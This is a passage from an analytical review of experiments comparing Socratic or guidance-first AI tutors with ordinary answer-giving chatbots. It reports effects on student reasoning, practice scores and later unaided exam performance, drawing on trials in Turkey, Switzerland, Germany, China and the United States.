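Comparisons with an ordinary chatbot cannot separate the effect of questions from the effect of withholding. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, compared two chatbots that were both forbidden to supply answers or essay text. They called theirs MAIKE. It ran on Ministral 3 8B, a small model that schools can host themselves, and worked in five steps:

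1. It analysed the student's essay, labelling each claim and supporting reason as strong or weak and judging the essay's logic, persuasiveness and treatment of opposing views. The student never saw these judgements.
2. It wrote eight critical questions about the weaknesses and picked one to ask.
3. In "Think" mode, it discussed that question with the student. For each reply, it updated its notes on the student, drafted three responses and sent the most suitable one, with at most one question in it.
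4. After five exchanges, or earlier if the student chose, it switched to "Write" mode and helped the student plan a revision without suggesting any wording.
5. When the student submitted a new draft, it compared the two versions and started again.

Favero and colleagues illustrate this with an invented essay that treats a correct answer as proof of learning. MAIKE asks how a correct answer shows that someone has learned, which is a reasoning question by KnowSim's definition.

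The control chatbot used the same model, screen, buttons and modes as MAIKE, but a single tutoring prompt replaced MAIKE's analysis and selection steps. The study therefore tested what a system of targeted questions adds to withholding answers. It could not isolate the effect of the questions, because MAIKE also kept notes on the student and reviewed each revision. MAIKE typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the control.

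Favero and colleagues studied 65 students from four Swiss schools, with an average age of 17, and randomly assigned them to chatbots within each class. The students worked alone for about 30 minutes on an essay about whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with their chatbot for about an hour. The researchers left out three students who had barely done the task. A researcher who did not know which chatbot a student had used sorted the messages by content. "Idea-level" messages were about the argument itself, and "surface" messages were about matters such as grammar or where to put a sentence.

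| What students did | MAIKE | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Messages typed per student (median) | 10 | 9 |
| Messages about ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Messages about surface matters | 32% | 44% |
| Returned to ideas after asking the chatbot to rephrase | 35% | 18% |
| Ended the round of discussion straight after an edit | 63% | 80% |
| Students whose essay score rose | 40% | 41% |
| Students whose essay score fell | 0% | 9% |

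The two groups typed about the same number of messages, but MAIKE's students used a larger share of them to discuss ideas. They also went back and forth between the discussion and the essay, while students with the control chatbot more often made an edit and moved on. The evidence that MAIKE's students discussed ideas more is suggestive, since the p-value rose from 0.029 to 0.087 once the researchers allowed for testing three such shares. A message also counted as idea-level if the student took up an idea from the chatbot, so the measure does not isolate independent thinking.

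The essays improved about equally often. Two teachers scored them without knowing which chatbot the student had used, but each trait had only three possible scores and most scores did not change between drafts. Such a coarse scale could easily miss a modest improvement. The researchers also dropped two of the five traits because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance.

Students who discussed ideas more did not improve more. Within the MAIKE group, the correlation between the number of idea-level messages and the change in essay score was 0.05. The correlation was 0.49 for the number of times a student followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit, compared with -0.14 in the control group. This was one of 13 measures, and the students were not assigned to edit more, so the result may be due to chance or to stronger students making more of these edits. Another possible explanation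 is that reasoning in a chat helps an essay only when the student then revises it.

### What students report about their own thinking

A German study used both students' own reports and ratings of their work, and the two gave different results. Degen and Asanov (2025) first reported the experiment in *Beyond Automation*. In it, 65 future biology teachers developed research questions with either a Socratic tutor or a chatbot that had no teaching instructions. The Socratic tutor asked students to clarify, justify and revise their questions, while the ordinary chatbot suggested new wordings or answered directly.

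Students who had used the Socratic tutor reported more reflection, independent thinking, critical engagement and self-regulation, according to a summary by Degen (2026) in *AI-mediated instructional guidance*. In interviews, students said they were irritated at first, but they also described a partner that made them think about their own thinking. The ordinary chatbot did better on speed and immediate usefulness.

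Two raters judged the research questions with PICOT, a checklist that covers the population, intervention, comparison, outcome and time frame of a planned study. The questions tended to improve in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. Students also tried to apply what they had learned to new tasks, some similar and some quite different. Degen writes that the transfer results "likewise showed statistically clear overall advantage". This sentence directly follows the finding of no difference, so the word "no" is almost certainly missing before "statistically". On that reading, the students who reported more critical thinking did not show it in their research questions or in the transfer tasks.

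The study in *Using Socratic AI to Support Research Question Development Among Pre-Service Biology Teachers* (2026) was also small, and attendance was uneven. Its data package describes a feasibility study with a convenience sample at the University of Kassel, in which 36 students used the Socratic tutor and 29 used the ordinary chatbot. Together they supplied 123 session records in the summer of 2025. Three sessions each would have given 195, so many students missed at least one.

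*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*, a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders, had more positive results. One group was a control, and another learned through Argument-Driven Inquiry, in which students investigate a question and defend their conclusions with evidence. A third group learned in the same way but also used ChatGPT's Study Mode. The third group gained more than the other two in scientific argument and critical thinking, and reported more confidence and cognitive engagement. Self-regulation did not differ reliably between the groups, although the German students had reported an improvement in it.

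No group in this trial used a chatbot that gave answers, so the trial can't show whether withholding answers contributed to the extra gains. The gains could have come from Study Mode's questions, from individual feedback of any kind, or from the novelty of using AI in class. The trial still supports adding Study Mode to this kind of lesson.

*AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (Namaziandost and Feng Teng, 2026) included the missing comparison with a generic chatbot. The study randomly assigned 90 male English learners in Iran to a Socratic chatbot, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group made the largest gains in critical thinking, argumentation and beliefs about the nature of knowledge, according to a summary by Favero and colleagues. Access to a generic chatbot alone cannot explain these gains, as it might in the Study Mode trial, but the two chatbots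 may have differed in more than the questions they asked.

Impressions of a session can also be misleading. In Lee and colleagues' KnowSim study, among 123 participants who took maths tests before and after their conversations, those who rated the conversations more highly tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of -0.27). They were rating the quality of the conversation, not their own thinking, but students rely on much the same impression to judge both.

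### Which changes recur

Students send more messages to a Socratic chatbot than to one that answers freely. This was true of both the Hong Kong pupils and the instructors. The withholding seems to be the cause, since MAIKE and the control chatbot both withheld text and received about the same number of messages.

Students also retrieve fewer answers when a chatbot won't supply them. The evidence comes from message logs rather than students' accounts of their own effort. It fits the Turkish trial, where the most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer. But a student who can't get the answer may stop trying, as many users of the hint-only chatbot did in the nuclear safety study. The Hong Kong and Swiss studies report totals for whole sessions, which would not reveal whether students' effort declined partway through.

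There is less support for a shift towards discussing ideas. Researchers who judged students' messages found one in the Hong Kong and Swiss studies, but the Swiss difference was no longer significant after correction, and the Hong Kong difference partly reflects how the messages were coded. The German evidence that students think more critically and independently comes from students' own reports. The Study Mode and Iranian trials report gains in critical thinking from before to after the teaching, but these gains don't show how students reasoned while using the chatbot.

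Other studies did not find better work during the conversation. The Hong Kong solutions, the German research questions and the Swiss essays were all about as good with either chatbot. But these studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The German and Swiss studies had about 30 students in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more. That is nearly the average effect of the step-based tutors in VanLehn's review.

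## Test scores after the assistant is taken away

Most of the studies described so far scored work that students did with a chatbot open. Two larger trials gave students an exam with no assistant. In both, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised with textbooks or a search engine. Students who had used a guidance-first tutor did about as well as students without AI in the trial at a Turkish high school, but much better in the trial in Chinese university courses.

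### A maths exam in Turkey

Bastani and colleagues tested GPT Base, the plain chatbot, and GPT Tutor, the guidance-first one, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try at both.

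For every exam problem, the teachers had written a similar practice problem. In one session, 11th graders practised finding lines parallel and perpendicular to a given line. On the exam they had to find the line through (1, -2) perpendicular to -x + 2y = 4. Students who had worked through the practice would have known how to start, so the exam was a fair test of whether they had learned from it, but not much of a test of whether they could apply it to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

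The researchers assigned whole classes to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or a control group that had only textbooks and notes. This was nearly as good as assigning individual students, because the school places students in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. That left 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. Independent graders marked the papers blind.

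On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 on the exam, so the problems were hard. The table, based on *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, shows how far each chatbot's users scored above or below the control group. The researchers adjusted these differences for students' earlier grades and for the teacher, grader, session and grade level.

| Difference from the control group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
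|---|---|---|
| Practice score | +0.137 (48%) | +0.361 (127%) |
| Practice score in SDs | +0.48 | +1.26 |
| Exam score | -0.054 (-17%) | -0.004 (-1%) |
| Exam score in SDs | -0.19 | -0.01 |
| Standard error of the exam difference | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Plausible range for the exam difference, in SDs | -0.35 to -0.04 | -0.11 to +0.08 |

Dividing each exam difference by 0.277, the SD of the control group's exam scores, converts it to SDs. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) get the same two exam figures when they compare AI trials. A loss of 0.19 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

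The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial many times. The plausible range in the table extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For GPT Base the whole range is below zero, so the loss is probably real, although it could be very small. For GPT Tutor the range includes zero, so students who used it showed no detectable gain over those who practised without AI.

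The trial was also precise enough to make a large gain from GPT Tutor unlikely. The top of the estimated range for its effect is 0.08 SD, about a tenth of the average effect of step-based tutors in VanLehn's review.

Bastani and colleagues report the same main figures in the version that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025, but the size of the exam loss depends on the method. Before the trial, they registered a simpler analysis that compares the groups' average scores without the adjustments. In that analysis, GPT Base's exam loss was 0.035, or about 11%, and GPT Tutor's was 0.006, which could easily be chance. GPT Tutor's students outscored GPT Base's by 0.028, or 0.10 SD, while the adjusted figures in the table imply a gap of 0.18 SD.

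Some possible problems with the trial turned out not to matter much. In five class sessions, students never got their assigned chatbot, for example because the laptops came late or the teacher forgot. Leaving these sessions out hardly changed the results. About 12% of students were absent from a typical session, but absence was equally common in all three groups. The result for GPT Tutor also stayed within 0.001 of zero when the researchers added the honours classes.

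Other limits of the trial are harder to address. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial did not measure what students remembered a week later. It took place at one school and used a model from 2023. The control group had no laptops, so the trial compares a chatbot on a laptop with paper and textbooks.

### Copying and wrong answers

GPT Base gave a correct answer only about half the time, so it could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods. Students could also have scored lower because they copied its answers and practised less. The difference matters for newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths but are just as easy to copy from.

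The researchers tested whether wrong methods from GPT Base had done the harm. They knew how often GPT Base got each practice problem wrong and which exam problem matched each one. If wrong methods were the cause, GPT Base's users should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong.

GPT Base's mistakes clearly hurt students during practice. Its users would have scored an estimated 0.362 above the control group on a problem it always solved correctly, but 0.086 below on one where it always used a wrong method. On the exam, the extra loss from wrong methods was only 0.029 (standard error 0.040), which is indistinguishable from zero.

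Arithmetic errors in the solutions hurt students' performance about as much as errors in the method. Students who followed a solution line by line should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily, so the result is consistent with students copying the last line without reading the others.

The researchers concluded that copying was the main cause. Their own estimates allow a rough split of the loss:

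- On problems that GPT Base always got right, its users still lost 0.035 on the exam.
- Wrong methods, which appeared in 42% of its answers, add 0.42 × 0.029, or about 0.012.
- Arithmetic errors, in 8% of answers, add 0.08 × 0.099, or about 0.008.

The total is 0.055, almost the same as the overall loss of 0.054. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the loss would have occurred even if GPT Base had made no mistakes. But that part of the loss, 0.035, has a standard error of 0.027, so it could be due to chance. Copying is the more likely explanation, but the trial doesn't prove that a chatbot with perfect answers would have lowered exam scores.

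Students who used GPT Tutor never saw GPT Base's answers, yet they also tended to do worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base got wrong. GPT Base's error rate therefore probably reflects something about the problems themselves, such as their type or wording, which makes it a weaker test of whether the chatbot's mistakes misled students.

GPT Tutor's users improved much more in practice than GPT Base's (127% against 48%), mainly because GPT Tutor's prompt contained worked solutions. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated practice gains were similar for the two groups (0.362 for GPT Base and 0.337 for GPT Tutor). We can therefore learn little from the overall gap about the value of hints.

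### Requests for answers and attempts at answers

The chat logs fit the copying explanation. The researchers categorized each student's first message about each problem. In the first session, 38% of these messages to GPT Base just repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session the figures were 26% and 36%, so well over half of conversations still began in one of these ways after students had a few weeks of experience.

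In the first session with GPT Tutor, only 6% of students' first messages asked for the answer, while 27% offered an attempt, such as "is f(0) = 6". In the fourth session, 24% offered an attempt and 22% asked for help solving the problem. The clearest change was in pasting in the question, which fell steadily from 31% to 13%. The researchers say that students learned to interact more substantively over time, but attempts dropped to 8% in the second session before recovering.

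Students could also make attempts without much thought, by sending guesses until GPT Tutor confirmed one. The researchers classed every attempt as a substantive message, whether or not the student had worked it out. Guessing would help explain why students did so well in practice but no better than the control group on the exam, though nobody has checked how common it was.

Students spent an average of 15.5 minutes per session with GPT Base and about two minutes longer with GPT Tutor. They also sent more messages per problem with GPT Tutor, and the number grew over the four sessions. As in the smaller studies, students had more conversation with the tutor but showed no clear gain in what they could do.

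### What the trial cannot separate

GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes as well as instructions to withhold answers. The trial therefore shows that the combination prevented a loss in test scores, but not that withholding answers would have done so alone.

Two more groups would have helped. One could have used a plain chatbot with the teachers' solutions in its prompt, which would have given correct answers on request. The other could have used a chatbot that withheld answers but had no solutions or notes. If the students given correct answers had also done worse on the exam, the case against giving answers would be much stronger.

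Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. After each exam, the researchers asked them how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base's users did not think they had done worse than the control group. GPT Tutor's users thought they had done better, although they had not. In exchange for AI help, GPT Base's users were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the control group, and GPT Tutor's users nearly four more.

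GPT Base raised practice scores most for students with below-average grades, and both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores within a class. On the exam, the spread was as wide as in the control group. A teacher who relied on homework done with a chatbot might wrongly conclude that weaker students were catching up.

### Guided ChatGPT against a search engine

The trial by Li, Liu and Ye in 12 analytics courses, which used the 200-word "guided discovery" prompt, comes closer to isolating the effect of the chatbot's instructions. According to *The Answer Machine*, the guided and standard chatbots used the same GPT-4 model, and neither had teachers' solutions for each problem. The trial compared both with a search engine. The figures below all come from this review, which misnames the researchers in its text but not in its citation, so the exact numbers may also contain errors.

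The 583 students worked on 7,695 practice problems and later answered 7,831 exam questions on paper. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than those with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on the exam. Students with guided discovery scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than those with a search engine, which put them 13.41 points above those with standard ChatGPT.

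If these points are out of 100, the loss from standard ChatGPT is close to the 5.4 points that GPT Base's users lost in Turkey. The results for the guidance-first tutors are very different, since GPT Tutor's users were 0.4 points behind their control group. The review gives no standard deviation for the exam, so the 9.23 points cannot be converted into the units used for other trials.

There are several possible reasons for the disagreement:

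- The students were older, and most had plenty of experience with chatbots. They rated their familiarity with them at 4.02 out of 5 on average.
- The guided discovery chatbot could help from the start, while GPT Tutor had to see some work first.
- GPT Tutor confirmed correct answers, which allowed guessing.
- The comparison group had a search engine, which may be a worse way to practise than a textbook and notes after a lesson on the same topic.

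Nobody has tested which of these matters. For now, the 9.23 points suggest that a guidance-first tutor can produce real gains, while the Turkish result suggests that it may produce none.

Standard ChatGPT lowered exam scores most on questions with a fixed set of options, such as multiple choice and true or false, where its users scored 7.7 points lower than students given a search engine. Copying could explain this, because a student using a chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question by copying one letter, but has to at least write out a written answer.

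Students using guided discovery spent 0.49 minutes (49%) longer on each problem than students using standard ChatGPT, so the latter spent only about a minute on each. Guided students also had 1.16 more rounds of conversation per problem and asked follow-up questions at a 56.5% higher rate. Their final answers were less similar to the chatbot's text.

Students who spent longer with standard ChatGPT did no better on the exam. With guided discovery, each extra minute was associated with a score 4.3 points higher. If those are minutes per problem, the extra half minute that guided-discovery students spent would account for only about 2 points of the 13.41-point gap between the two chatbots. Most of the gap would then come from how students used their time. However, students chose how long to work, and those who worked longer may also have cared more about the course.

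Students more familiar with the course gained more from guided discovery, by 6.55 points for each additional unit of familiarity. If that held across the whole scale, the average gain of 9.23 points would disappear for a student about 1.4 units less familiar than average. This rough extrapolation suggests that beginners may gain nothing from a tutor that leaves the last steps to them. Students with more experience of chatbots also gained more. For GPT Tutor, Bastani's team found little difference in the effect on exam scores by earlier grades, private tutoring or study hours.

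Students said they preferred the guided chatbot and rated it higher for information quality, usefulness and value for learning, but they used standard ChatGPT 12.9% more often. They also thought standard ChatGPT had made them work harder in a productive way, much as the Turkish students misjudged what they had learned.

### People who ask for answers and people who ask for hints

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compared people who asked an ordinary chatbot for hints with people who asked it for answers. Its three randomised experiments included 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then solved three more without it. The chatbot had each problem and its solution in its prompt, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer.

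The first experiment used fractions. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, and the control group solved 74%. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 earlier problems, on the grounds that they could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. More weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group, which made the assistant look more harmful than it was.

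The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people, who took a short test before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD (71% against 77%), almost the same as the loss from GPT Base in Turkey. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%.

Liu and her co-authors also counted how often people pressed a "skip" button, as a measure of persistence. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping meant a participant did not want to try. AI users skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%). In the second experiment the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

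At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people how they had used the assistant. The table compares the results on the three final problems. The last column shows how much the share of problems solved changed from the opening test.

| How people used the assistant | Number | Solved | Skipped | Change since the opening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | -11 points |
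| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, which had no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The people who asked for answers did worse than everyone else. Their solve rate was 12 points lower than the control group's and their skip rate was 6 points higher, so giving up could account for as much as half of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do.

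People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This is close to the result for GPT Tutor in Turkey, a chatbot that gave only hints and neither helped nor hurt students.

People chose how to use the assistant, which weakens the comparison. The 37 people who ignored it did best, at 89%. They didn't learn fractions from it, so they were probably better at the task, or more determined, from the start. The same could be true of those who asked for hints. The opening test showed no significant differences between the groups, but it would have missed many differences in skill because it had only three easy, one-step problems, while the final problems took three steps.

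People also described their own use after finishing, and may have misremembered. The researchers confirmed from the chat logs that most of those who reported no use had sent no messages. To test whether asking for hints causes better results, they would have to assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints. They call this an important open question, but expect Socratic chatbots to be no more than "band-aids" while people can get answers so easily elsewhere.

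Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners towards learning instead of copying raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Of these four, only the Turkish trial told the chatbot to withhold answers. The others used a structured sequence of prompts, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. The remaining two experiments found no gain, and in several trials ordinary chatbots did not lower test scores.

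### Weeks and years later

A same-day exam cannot show whether a loss lasts. *The Answer Machine* reports that the advantage of guided discovery in the analytics courses remained in an assessment some weeks later, but the review does not give its size.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months, during which students started using AI at different times. They compared score changes between students who had started and those who had not. After students started, their homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

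These losses are large, and they came from ordinary school life rather than four special sessions. But students chose when to start using AI. Someone already losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and their exam scores might have fallen anyway. The study also had no group with a guidance-first tutor, so it cannot show whether one would have prevented the losses.

Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users scored the same on the exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework. This pattern supports the idea that skipped work caused the loss.

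Delayed tests of AI tutoring are still rare. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help in a maths practice program. One version of the program was built around mastery, defined as getting three problems in a row right. More students reached that mark, but the mastery routine alone did not improve their scores on a later test. The best results on that test came when the routine included AI tutoring. The gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material students had practised, so it is unclear whether the tutoring helped them with anything new.

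## When a direct explanation teaches as well or better

Students who took answers from a chatbot did worse on later exams in several of these trials. But students do learn from reading solved problems, which is why textbooks have always printed them. Decades of experiments with solved problems, and several recent trials with AI, suggest that students sometimes learn more from a full explanation than from a series of hints.

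### What beginners learn from worked examples

The worked-example effect is the finding that beginners often learn more by studying solved problems than by solving the same problems themselves. The classic demonstration is John Sweller and Graham Cooper's 1985 paper, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. School students learned to rearrange equations, such as solving a = ag + b for a. Some solved every practice problem, while others alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one.

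On a test with similar problems, the students who had studied examples took about 44 seconds, compared with 78 for the others, and made about half as many errors. They had also spent much less time practising. The examples gave no clear advantage on problems with a different structure.

The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only a few new items. A beginner looking for the line through (-2, 3) parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0 has no method to follow, so they have to keep the equation, the point and the form of the answer in mind while they try one move after another. They may find the answer and still not notice that parallel lines can share the same x and y terms, because the search took up all their attention. A worked example removes the search, so they can concentrate on each step and the reason for it.

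A student who has solved twenty such problems remembers the method as a single unit and no longer needs to search for a solution. Reading a worked solution then takes time and effort away from practice without adding anything. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues showed in 2001 that worked examples helped trade apprentices at first, but the advantage faded as the apprentices gained experience, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

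By this reasoning, hints suit a student who knows that parallel lines have equal slopes and only needs a reminder, while a student in the first lesson on the topic would do better with a full solution. But in the experiments, students never had to hand in the problem that was solved for them, and they were given another to solve straight afterwards. A chatbot that solves an assigned homework problem on request meets neither condition. The research better supports a chatbot that solves a similar problem instead.

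### Explained solutions, hints and bare answers

In an early test of AI help, Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, recruited 274 adults online in spring 2023 to compare explained solutions with hints and with answers alone. Participants took a three-question test in algebra or statistics, worked through five practice problems, and took the same test again. One group could read worked solutions by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. A second group had hints written by human tutors, some of them questions that broke the problem into smaller tasks. The control group learned only whether their answers were right. Everyone could also ask for the bare answer and paste it in.

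| Help during practice | First test | Second test | Gain (points) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 | 5 min 40 s |
| Hints by human tutors | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 | 7 min 58 s |
| Worked solutions by ChatGPT | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 | 8 min 13 s |

People who could get an answer but no explanation learned almost nothing. The group given ChatGPT's solutions gained reliably more than they did (p = 0.011), while the difference in gains between the ChatGPT and tutor-hint groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The ChatGPT group also started with the lowest scores, so it had the most room to improve.

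On one topic, finding the equation of a line, the ChatGPT group's score rose from 19% to 29%, while the control group's fell from 33% to 26%. The groups had only 28 and 18 people, and a score of 29% means that most people who read the solutions still could not do the problems. Pardos and Bhandari had removed every faulty solution beforehand because about a third of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong.

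*When AI meets the classroom* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) describes two experiments by European Commission researchers with 122 students at schools in Brussels and Seville. One compared explanations with bare answers, and the other compared Socratic questioning with direct answers. In the first, students estimated the value of the coins in a jar with the help of a chatbot's estimate. Those who also saw how the chatbot had reached its number made more accurate estimates. Because students had this help while estimating, the result shows that they used the explanation well, but not that they learned to estimate.

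In the second experiment of Blasco and Charisi's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, students did school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot or one that answered directly. The Socratic chatbot drew more interaction but did not significantly improve learning, and a larger share of students found it less helpful. Students in general had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations once the chatbot was gone. With about 60 students per chatbot, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, so Socratic questioning could still have modestly helped or harmed learning.

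*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of withholding, and it used a newer model, GPT-5. It analysed data from 199 American college students recruited online, who answered 13 practice questions about the multimedia principle, a rule about combining words and pictures in teaching. GPT-5 gave feedback after each attempt, using the lecturer's slides. One group's feedback always included the correct answer and an explanation. The other group first received encouragement and hints, and saw the answer with an explanation only if they still struggled.

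Students who got the answer after their first attempt did better on the final test than those who got hints first, with an adjusted average of 11.24 out of 20 against 10.40 (p = 0.02), a gap of roughly 0.27 SD judging from the other figures in the paper. Both groups practiced for about half an hour. Students who got hints first felt more encouraged and more independent, but reported more mental effort.

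Cao and colleagues examined whether students' behaviour explained the gap in scores. Students who got hints first needed three or more attempts on an average of 2.1 questions, compared with 1.5 in the other group. Each additional such question was associated with a final score 0.33 points lower, perhaps because some students were guessing, though the extra attempts may also reflect students' difficulty with the material. Feeling encouraged was associated with higher scores and roughly offset this, so together the two factors explain almost none of the gap.

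Both groups had to submit an attempt before receiving feedback, so students in the direct group could not just ask for the answer as they would with an ordinary chatbot, although a careless attempt was enough to get it. The experiment therefore supports explaining fully after an attempt. This fits earlier research on feedback without AI, summarised by Cao and colleagues. A meta-analysis of 40 studies found that students learned more from feedback with explanations than from being given only the correct answer or told only whether they were right or wrong. Another study found that students with little prior knowledge gained the most from explanations, as expected from the worked-example research.

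### Studying with a chatbot always open

Students who are learning a text rather than solving problems can use a chatbot without asking for the answer to an exercise. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to read seven pages of an introductory economics textbook, then took a multiple-choice test that paid 25 cents per correct answer. One group could, from the start, question a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the text. A second group could use the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes, and a control group had only the text.

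Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD above the control group. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 SD above the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The researchers had expected the delay to help, because students would read before leaning on the tutor.

Students with open access still read the text for almost six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more often as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened and fewer after that. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students had built up questions while reading that they could not resolve as they arose. Most students would have chosen the delay for themselves. The control group thought it best to read for about 17 minutes before consulting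 a tutor.

Neither tutor in this trial withheld answers, so the result is about the timing of help and is weak evidence about Socratic questioning. Students could not take notes or highlight the text, so the control group studied under unusually poor conditions. In an English trial with 344 pupils, those who took notes on a text, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who had only a chatbot, which suggests that this restriction matters. The evidence on timing is also inconsistent. In a Spanish trial with 105 university students, a program that decided when to offer a chatbot produced better reading scores than unrestricted access, but not better scores than no chatbot.

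Besides comparing other researchers' experiments, Contractor and Reyes ran their own in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. In half of the sessions, they could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, which had no special instructions. In the other half, they could use only ordinary sources, such as Google and Wikipedia.

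On a test straight afterwards, which allowed no resources, students from the AI sessions scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, on new questions, they led by 5.1 points, which was also 0.27 SD because scores were less spread out. Only about two thirds of the students with access to AI used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Students in the AI sessions also cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

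The ChatGPT logs help explain why an ordinary chatbot did no harm here. Students most often asked it to explain a concept. The researchers used a language model to sort the AI users by their conversations. It classified 49% as working with the chatbot ("augmentation") and 32% as having it do the work for them ("automation"), while the rest did both or went off topic. The table shows each group's advantage over students without AI.

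| Advantage over students without AI (SD) | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay quality, written with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality, a week later without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had it. The other group's essays were not much better at first but were 0.22 SD better a week later, although that gain could be chance. Even the students who had ChatGPT write for them did not fall behind on the knowledge tests. They read what they handed in, whether or not they had to, and the tests covered the essay's topic.

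### Asking for code and asking for explanations

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers who learned a new tool with an unrestricted AI assistant did worse on a later quiz than those who learned without one. The study gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and examples that everyone received. Both groups took the quiz without AI.

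The programmers with the assistant scored 17% lower than those without it, a gap of 0.74 SD, and did not finish significantly faster. The group without it scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with the assistant completed. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them.

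Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
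| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people with the best scores received complete solutions, just like the four who scored 39%, but they used them differently. This is how worked examples are meant to be used, and it fits the ICAP framework's prediction that constructive activity teaches more. Two people are far too few to establish that their approach caused their scores, though, and they may have been the most curious of the group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises this self-selection problem with the usage patterns in both this study and the Middlebury one, since participants chose how to use the AI and researchers grouped them afterwards.

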